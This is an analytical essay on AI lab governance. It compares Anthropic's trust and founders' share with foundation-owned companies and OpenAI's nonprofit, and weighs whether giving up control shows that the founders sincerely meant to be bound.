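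Selection could explain some of the result. Founders seldom give a foundation a company that is about to fail, and many foundations can't sell the business even when a buyer could run it better. A study of survival may also record an independent company as lost when a competitor buys it at a high price, though its owners may be pleased with the sale. Foundations may replace managers less often because they are patient with good ones, or because they are too slow to dismiss bad ones.

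Results on profits and social behavior at foundation-owned companies are mixed but not alarming. A comparison of German companies found that foundation-owned ones performed slightly worse financially than similar family firms. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that, in a study across 28 countries, foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings while remaining financially competitive. Companies often score higher on such ratings for publishing policies and reports, so the ratings are a rough guide to whether a company would give up profit to prevent harm.

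The research also covers large listed companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024) describes a study of 411 listed companies between 2003 and 2021, including foundation-controlled ones as old as Husqvarna, a Swedish manufacturer founded in 1689. These studies make it hard to argue that a company will fail simply because its directors answer to a body that doesn't seek personal profit. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic, because most of the foundations own large stakes in their companies, while Anthropic's trust has no economic stake.

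### Why the form is common there and rare in the United States

Inheritance is one reason Denmark has many foundations. If a founder leaves a company to four children, they may disagree over it, and they may have to sell shares to pay the tax. A foundation has no heirs, so it can keep the company whole. Some founders of Danish companies also had no children who wanted to run the business, or did not trust the ones who did.

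Tax rules also affect how many foundations own companies, and those rules have changed many times. Denmark lets foundations deduct grants for public purposes from their taxable income and generally doesn't tax the dividends they receive from companies they control, which makes a foundation a practical long-term owner. But taxes on transferring a company to a foundation have at times discouraged founders from creating new ones, so the number that exist today partly reflects decisions made under older laws.

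American tax law strongly discourages foundations from controlling companies. Since 1969, a private charitable foundation and the people closely connected with it have generally been unable to hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock together for long. A foundation that receives more as a gift usually has five years to reduce the holding, and the penalty for refusing can reach 200% of the excess. In 2018 Congress added an exception for foundations that own all of a company and give its profits to charity, but it doesn't cover companies with outside investors. Hershey's trust, which supports a school, falls outside the main rule.

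Denmark also has a special law for foundations that run businesses, and a government agency supervises them. American founders have had no equally standard form to copy. Traditionally, a trust had to have beneficiaries who could enforce it, unless it was a charity. Delaware and some other states now allow a trust to serve a purpose instead of beneficiaries, and Anthropic chose this form.

These differences explain why few American founders give a whole company to a charity, but they don't fully explain why so few have done what Anthropic's founders did. The tax on large holdings is aimed at charitable foundations, whereas Anthropic's trust is not a charity and its share has no claim on profits. A founder could have created such a share without giving away any wealth, and Delaware has long let one class of shares elect most of a company's directors. Google in 2004 and Facebook in 2012 could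 have used the same legal tools, even if nobody had yet combined them in this way.

American founders who mainly want protection from the stock market can also use supervoting shares, which can prevent a takeover and let the founder stay in charge. A founder with children to provide for might prefer these shares to a trust, and bankers and investors already know how to value them. A new design brings legal costs and questions from investors, so founders' reluctance to lose power isn't the only reason the arrangement is rare.

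### Anthropic's claim to have no direct precedent

According to UA.News, Anthropic says its structure has no direct precedent among public companies. But most of the structure's individual parts have precedents, including some at listed companies.

| Part of Anthropic's structure | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| A special class of shares elects most directors | The New York Times Company |
| A body outside the founder's family chooses most directors of a listed company | Carlsberg |
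| The body with the votes has almost no economic stake | Bosch's voting partnership |
| One special share protects a public purpose | Reuters |
| Founders' votes adjust so that new shares don't dilute them | Palantir |

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is the closest precedent for the founders' half of the structure. When it listed in 2020, it created Class F shares for three founders, Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and Stephen Cohen. The number of votes these shares carry varies so that the founders can have up to 49.999999% of the total, and a majority of the three decides how to cast the votes. They keep this power as long as they together own at least 100 million Palantir shares.

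Like Palantir's, Anthropic's Class F share has a variable number of votes and a group of founders who decide by majority. It goes further by carrying more than half of the general vote and not requiring the founders to keep a minimum economic stake. But the votes of Palantir's founders count for more, because no outside trust elects most of Palantir's directors.

Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' terms after its founders leave. Once the Class F share is gone, the company will divide its directors into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, KSL reported. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to slow takeovers, but most large American companies now elect all their directors every year.

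Only the combination seems to be new. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of the directors and has no economic stake, founders with a majority of the remaining votes, and public shareholders whose financial interests the directors may put second. Carlsberg has no founders with special votes, Bosch's parent has no public shareholders, and Palantir has no trust with power over its board. Anthropic's claim is therefore reasonable if "direct precedent" means the same combination, but a reader could easily conclude that the idea of a disinterested body choosing directors was new.

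The claim also depends on the trust choosing a majority of the board. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. It nominates a fourth, but appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. This may explain why commentators doubted the trust's right to its fourth seat.

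If that account is right, the founders can't put their own candidate in the fourth seat, but they can reject the trust's candidates or protect a director whom the trust wants to remove. If the seat were empty, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the general vote. Anthropic would then be a borderline case under the test of who chooses a majority, and the Carlsberg Foundation, which needs no founder's consent, would have the stronger form of control.

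## What the rarity shows about the founders' intentions

People who think that the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI meant to be bound can argue as follows:

1. Technology founders value control and usually keep it when they can.
2. These founders could have kept it.
3. They gave it up.
4. Founders who did not mean to be bound would seldom do so.
5. Giving up control is therefore evidence that these founders meant to be bound.

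Founders intend to be bound if they want someone else to be able to overrule them even when they are sure they are right. That is a stronger intention than wanting advice or a board that will probably agree. The argument is only that giving up the choice of directors makes this intention more likely, so a partly true premise can still support it.

### Testing the premises

The safest premise is that technology founders in general value control. Founders with more bargaining power get more extra votes, and most of the largest technology companies go public with such votes in place. Anthropic's founders took the Class F share in 2026, which they would hardly have done if they did not care about control. This helps the argument because it suggests that they valued the power to choose most directors when they gave it up.

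It is less clear that the founders could have kept control. Jesse Fried, who studied mission guardians with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that Anthropic's founders "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted." He was contrasting them with OpenAI's leaders, who had to work around an existing charity. He did not say how much the founders could have demanded from their investors.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic's four-member board as it stood in July 2023, just before the present trust began. The members were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Luke Muehlhauser and Yasmin Razavi. Daniela Amodei represented common stockholders. Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, represented the Series A investors, and Razavi represented the Series C investors. Founders and investors had two seats each, which Ewens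 and Malenko would classify as shared control. The founders may have had more control in 2021, when they agreed to the first version of the trust, but by 2023 they apparently had control of about half the board to give away.

This premise is plausible for OpenAI only in 2015. Fried says that OpenAI chose its original nonprofit form and that its leaders then did the best they could under the constraints that form created. The founders could have started an ordinary company in 2015, but the lab they kept control of would have had no products.

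Vox also wrote that Anthropic's founders were "ceding control" of the board. The founders did accept that outsiders would choose most of the directors, but some of their investors gave up a seat too. Of the three seats that the trust was due to fill, one was new, one belonged to the Series A investors and one belonged to the common stockholders. So the founders gave up one existing seat and the chance to compete for the new one. The board has since grown to seven, and Daniela Amodei still sits on it.

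The remaining premise is that founders who did not intend to be bound would rarely give up control. The whole argument depends on this premise, and counting companies cannot establish it.

### Why rarity alone is not enough

Suppose that 5% of founders intend to be bound. In one hypothetical case, 40% of these founders give up control, and so do 0.1% of the rest. In another, the rates are 10% and 1.68%. The table shows the results for 100,000 founders.

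| | Rates of 40% and 0.1% | Rates of 10% and 1.68% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders who mean to be bound | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| How many of them cede control | 2,000 | 500 |
| Other founders | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| How many of them cede control | 95 | 1,596 |
| All who cede control | 2,095 (2.1%) | 2,096 (2.1%) |
| Probability that a founder who cedes control means to be bound | 95% | 24% |

In both worlds, 2.1% of founders cede control. That rate alone is not enough to tell whether a particular founder who did so was almost certainly sincere or probably insincere.

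The two worlds differ in the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the act is if a founder means to be bound than if she doesn't. It is 400 when the rates are 40% and 0.1%, and about 6 when they are 10% and 1.68%. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

A 5% probability of sincerity means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 400 gives about 21 to 1, or a probability of 95%. Multiplying them by 6 gives about 6 to 19, or 24%. Even 24% is much higher than 5%, so the act is evidence of sincerity in both cases, though in the second case sincerity is still less likely than not.

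If only 2.1% of all founders cede control, then at most about 2.2% of those who don't mean to be bound can do so. But rarity also limits how often sincere founders do it. When Anthropic is added to Ritter's 3,365 technology listings, its arrangement makes up about 0.03% of the total. If 5% of those companies' founders had meant to be bound, no more than 0.6% of the sincere ones ceded control in this way. Counting only listings with more than one class of shares, where founders more often had control to give, raises that ceiling to about 6%. Either very few founders want to be bound, or most who do never set up anything like Anthropic's trust. The rarer the arrangement is, the more its adoption must depend on something besides the founders' sincerity, such as knowing that it is possible or having investors who will accept it.

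### What an insincere founder risks

The 2023 paper *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* points out that everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it. A commitment is therefore most informative when an insincere founder would lose a lot by making it.

Suppose that ceding control brings a founder benefits worth *B*, such as easier hiring. If the outside body ever overrules her on something important, she loses *C*, and she thinks the chance of this is *q*. A founder with no wish to be bound will still cede control if

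*B* > *q* × *C*

If the benefits are worth $100 million to her and being overruled would cost her $5 billion, she comes out ahead as long as *q* is below 2%. She can make *q* small by choosing friendly trustees, putting off the handover for years or keeping a way to cancel the arrangement. Each of these makes insincere founders more likely to cede control, so ceding it is weaker evidence of sincerity. If she expected a 30% chance that independent trustees would overrule her, she would need a much better reason to go ahead.

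Anthropic's 2023 design had all three features to some extent, since the company chose the first trustees, the handover was gradual and stockholders could change the trust. But according to Morley and colleagues, the majority stockholders needed to change it would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. A founder who wanted an easy way out would have preferred the opposite, because she would most want to cancel the trust once the technology was powerful.

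The arrangement also had drawbacks that the founders could have foreseen. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the most prominent early adopters of such structures. Weiss writes that these structures can put a company at a disadvantage in raising money, and that managers who fear outsiders will replace them may put less time into research. Fried thinks having to persuade a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Daniela Amodei told Vox in 2023 that Anthropic might be the wrong company for investors who cared only about their returns.

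These drawbacks turned out to be smaller than one might have expected, at least in fundraising. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. But the founders' intentions should be judged by what they expected when they agreed to the trust. By the summer of 2023 Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion, compared with more than $11 billion at OpenAI, so it could not assume that investors would accept any terms it liked.

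### Other reasons for ceding control

Founders may distrust investors without distrusting themselves. Fried and Reiter see three beliefs behind any decision to appoint mission guardians: that the company should benefit society, that directors chosen by investors won't make it do so, and that guardians can represent society instead. None of these involves doubt about the founders, so a founder could hold all three, consider herself the mission's best guardian, and want a trust mainly to keep investors from taking over the board.

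If this had been Anthropic's only aim, a veto like the one Reuters's trustees have, or extra votes for the founders, would have been enough. The founders instead agreed to let the trust choose directors who could fire any founder. Anthropic's 2023 example of leaders tempted to release a model before checking it carefully concerns founders as well as investors.

One could tell the two aims apart by looking at what founders do with a trust once they have another way to keep investors out. Anthropic's founders got one in 2026, the Class F share, and they kept the trust. But ending it weeks before a stock market listing would have been embarrassing and might have required the trustees' consent, so their keeping it is weaker evidence than if they could have ended it quietly.

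#### Recruiting people who care about safety

A founder may give up control because talented researchers prefer to work for companies whose founders have done so. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) credits OpenAI's nonprofit focus with helping it hire several top researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, when it started. *AI Governance*, an article from the investment firm Variant, argues that labs become public benefit corporations partly to reassure the people they want to recruit. It mentions Jan Leike, who resigned as co-head of OpenAI's safety team in May 2024. TIME reported that Leike joined Anthropic later that month, after saying that safety at OpenAI had come second to products.

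Recruiting alone doesn't easily explain Anthropic's trust. Anthropic was already a PBC, which was a way to appeal to recruits while giving up less control. The founders also wrote the first version of the trust into investment documents in 2021 but do not seem to have publicized it much until 2023. That delay would be strange if the trust was meant to attract recruits, although they could have told job candidates about it in private.

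Founders who mainly want recruits will care about how an arrangement looks, while founders who want to be bound will also care about terms that no recruit is likely to read. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. The rising majority needed to change its trust is a technical term that made the trust harder to undo. But the trust agreement was still secret in early October 2026, so staff who joined because of the trust may not have known how strong it was.

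#### Reassuring donors and regulators

OpenAI's founders needed donors in 2015, and a nonprofit gives donors some assurance that their money won't become somebody else's profit. A company that warns about its own technology may also want to reassure governments. Variant gives this as another reason for labs to become PBCs, and Weiss suggests that structures like Anthropic's and OpenAI's may work better as public relations than as ways to enforce a safety commitment.

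But a charity started to please donors is still a charity, and its founders accept a state's supervision along with the donations, whether or not they wanted it. This motive therefore weakens the case that the founders meant to be bound, but not the constraint itself.

Anthropic has to reassure both the public, which may like the idea of trustees who can stand up to the founders, and investors, who may fear it. The general counsel's assurance in November 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic was meant for investors and customers. A company that meant to be bound should be willing to describe the trustees' powers the same way to everyone, including investors who would prefer weaker ones. Anthropic was doing better on this by 2026. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its public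 purpose.

Leaders may also reveal their intentions when the people they once had to reassure matter less. By December 2024 OpenAI depended much more on investors than on donors, and it proposed to end the nonprofit's control. This fits the view that the nonprofit had been a way to attract money and goodwill. But nine of OpenAI's 11 founders had left or taken extended leave by 2024, according to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, so the proposal is weak evidence of what most of them had wanted nine years earlier.

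#### Settling rivalry among founders

A group of ambitious founders may prefer control by an outside body to control by one of their own. This may be why OpenAI's founders kept their nonprofit in 2017, when they could not agree on who would run a for-profit company. Each of them could accept a limit on his own power because it also limited the others.

Anthropic's seven founders had nearly equal stakes, so they also had to share power. Dario Amodei's stake is among the smallest that any founder and chief executive has taken into a public offering in recent decades, according to The Next Web. But the founders did not need outsiders to stop one of them from dominating. Founder LLC gives each founder one vote, which deals with rivalry without giving anyone else a say. The founders could have set up something similar in 2021 without the trust.

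If founders let an outside body choose directors because of rivalry among themselves, they should lose interest in it when the rivals leave. OpenAI's history fits this fairly well, because Musk left in 2018, Sutskever left in 2024, and the proposal to end the nonprofit's control came later that year. But a growing need for money would explain the proposal equally well. All seven members of Anthropic's Founder LLC are still at the company, so this explanation can't be tested there until some of them leave.

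Ceding control can also bring founders indirect gains, such as a reputation for public spirit.

#### Why the comparison with other companies is misleading

The motives of recruiting, reassurance and rivalry are probably much stronger at an AI lab than at a company that makes accounting software. If nobody thought a company's product was dangerous, few programmers would choose to work there because a trust elected its directors. The rarity of such trusts among technology companies therefore doesn't show how often insincere founders of AI labs would set one up.

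Suppose that 40% of AI founders who mean to be bound cede control, and that 20% of the others do so for one of these reasons. The likelihood ratio is then only 2. If 5% of all AI founders mean to be bound, the probability that a founder who cedes control means to be bound is about 10%. But people who leave a lab because they are worried about safety may be much more likely than most founders to want a check on themselves. If 30% of them mean to be bound, the probability rises to about 46%.

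Two labs out of nine are far too few to estimate these rates. Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's arrangement from the inside, so their decision to create a trust is not a second independent case. That experience could have made them more sincere about being bound, or just better at designing something that looked good.

### Anthropic's extra votes in 2026

The founders' decisions to keep the trust and to take 50.1% of the general vote suggest different intentions. If the founders never meant to be bound, they would have liked the extra votes, but they would also have had a reason to weaken the trust while rewriting the company's charter. If they did mean to be bound, they would have kept the trust and might have wanted the votes to protect it.

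The prospectus went through seven drafts. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a lawyer who works on such deals, says that the first draft had no founders' share and that a later one added it. Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June, according to Gioino, and The Straits Times reported that Reuters had seen a version with the share by 28 September, so the founders' votes entered the plan sometime that summer. First drafts often leave out terms that are still being negotiated, so the omission doesn't prove that the founders ever intended to list without extra votes.

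Jay Kreps's seat on the board was empty throughout those months, and the trust's directors did not have a majority. Nothing public shows whether these directors asked for the founders' share, approved it reluctantly or had no objection. The share would look much more like protection for the trust if they had asked for it, and like an attempt by the founders to regain power if they had opposed it.

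The timing is weak evidence of the founders' intentions, because founders who wanted to protect the trust and founders who wanted more power for themselves would both have acted before the listing. The Legal 500 advises founders to settle control before they sell any shares to the public. It gives the example of Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders tried to add to their control seven years late and are now in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

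Keeping a trust while taking extra votes is mixed evidence about founders' intentions, so it should change an earlier judgment only moderately. Suppose that 30% of founders who sincerely mean to be bound would do both, compared with 50% of other founders. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6. Someone who was 95% sure that the founders were sincere would now be about 92% sure, and someone who put the probability at 24% would lower it to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would turn a strong belief in the founders' sincerity into a strong belief that they were insincere.

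The details of the trust's powers could matter more than the extra votes. One of the trust's four board seats may depend on a committee on which Daniela Amodei sits. If thezvi is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the founders have also kept a say in whether to overrule it. Founders who meant to be bound would have had a good reason to give up that say. A rule that let only employees and outside shareholders overrule the trustees would have protected the company from bad trustees just as well.

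### OpenAI's nonprofit after 2025

OpenAI's leaders proposed to end the nonprofit's power but, under pressure from two attorneys general, let it keep that power. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who runs an organization that campaigns for safe technology, argues that the public still suffered a "poignant loss" because the nonprofit no longer has exclusive control over AGI.

The nonprofit's continuing right to appoint directors is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted in 2025. The December 2024 proposal is better evidence, and it counts against the view that they wanted to be bound. They may have sincerely changed their minds in the following months, but people often withdraw a plan they expect a regulator to refuse, even if they still like it.

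The same events make the founders' choice in 2015 look more serious. The founders picked a legal form that OpenAI's later leaders could not undo alone, even with tens of billions of dollars at stake. If they understood this in 2015, they probably did mean to be bound. But they may not have understood it, or may have thought it didn't matter because the lab would never be worth much, which would have made the commitment easier to make.

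OpenAI's planned listing may provide better evidence of what its leaders want now. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. If OpenAI instead accepted a lower price and kept the Foundation's powers, its present leaders would themselves have chosen to be bound despite the cost.

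### Three separate conclusions

The founders may have been sincere when they acted, they may be bound now, and their companies may behave well. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people easily infer one from another.

#### The founders were sincere when they acted

Rarity can support this claim, but how much depends on the likelihood ratio. The case is strongest for Anthropic's founders between 2021 and 2023. They probably had a good deal of control to give up, they accepted directors who could dismiss them, and recruiting and rivalry would explain only some of what they did. They also had a longer history with the idea. TIME reports that Dario Amodei, while working at OpenAI, wrote most of its charter, which commits the company to developing powerful AI safely.

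Rarity is weaker evidence of the intentions of OpenAI's founders in 2015, because the control they gave up was worth little and a charity could attract donors. TIME credits Altman with helping to design the structure that let directors dismiss him in 2023. He may well have wanted such a check in 2015, but he could still have regretted it by 2024, because the rarity of a structure doesn't show how long its founders' intentions last.

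#### The founders are bound now

Whether founders are bound depends on what the documents allow and on what would happen if somebody acted on them. Sincere founders can fail to bind themselves because their lawyers leave a loophole, or because staff and investors are strong enough to reverse a board's decision. They can also be bound when they no longer want to be, as OpenAI's leaders were in 2025.

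If anything, the rarity of these arrangements is a reason for doubt. Courts, investors and managers have had more than a century to find the weak points of ordinary boards, but very little time to find those of Anthropic's trust. Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the trust prevail in a dispute, and Gadinis (2026), in slides for a class on corporate law and AI, calls the arrangements at both companies "untested machinery".

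Gadinis also treats a company's choice of legal form as a signal of how it will be governed. Such a signal can be worth little. However sincere Musk was in 2023, xAI dropped its benefit-corporation status after about a year, and the status no longer bound him.

#### The companies will behave well

Rarity supports this claim least of all. Even directors who are completely independent of the founders have to deal with other people who want profit. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that both companies will drift toward maximizing profit despite their structures. It attributes this to "superstakeholders", people and companies other than ordinary shareholders who have been promised a large part of a lab's future profits, such as employees with valuable equity. A trust can choose directors, but the directors still need researchers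 who could leave for a competitor and cloud companies that could ask for something in return.

Outside directors can also be wrong. Fried and Reiter agree with the usual criticism that guardians may do too little, but argue that guardians may also do too much, a danger they consider underexplored. At OpenAI, some of the researchers who cared most about safety left after the directors' failed attempt to dismiss Altman. If founders are more cautious than the directors who can overrule them, the founders make the company less safe by giving up control.

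A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in February 2026 gives some idea of how much structure matters. According to an analysis on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, OpenAI had the most elaborate arrangements for protecting its mission but did not visibly resist the government's demands, whereas Anthropic had a simpler structure and resisted at great commercial risk. The analysis attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader rather than the company's form. The dates support this reading, because directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority at Anthropic until April. Two companies in one dispute can't establish a general rule, and OpenAI may have objected in private. But if the analysis is right, a founder used his own power in the best-known case of Anthropic accepting a large risk for its principles.

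Good behavior by one lab might not make AI much safer. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into any profitable business that a company with guardians gives up. Anthropic's leaders seem to have a similar worry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. But on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if its competitors do, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless.
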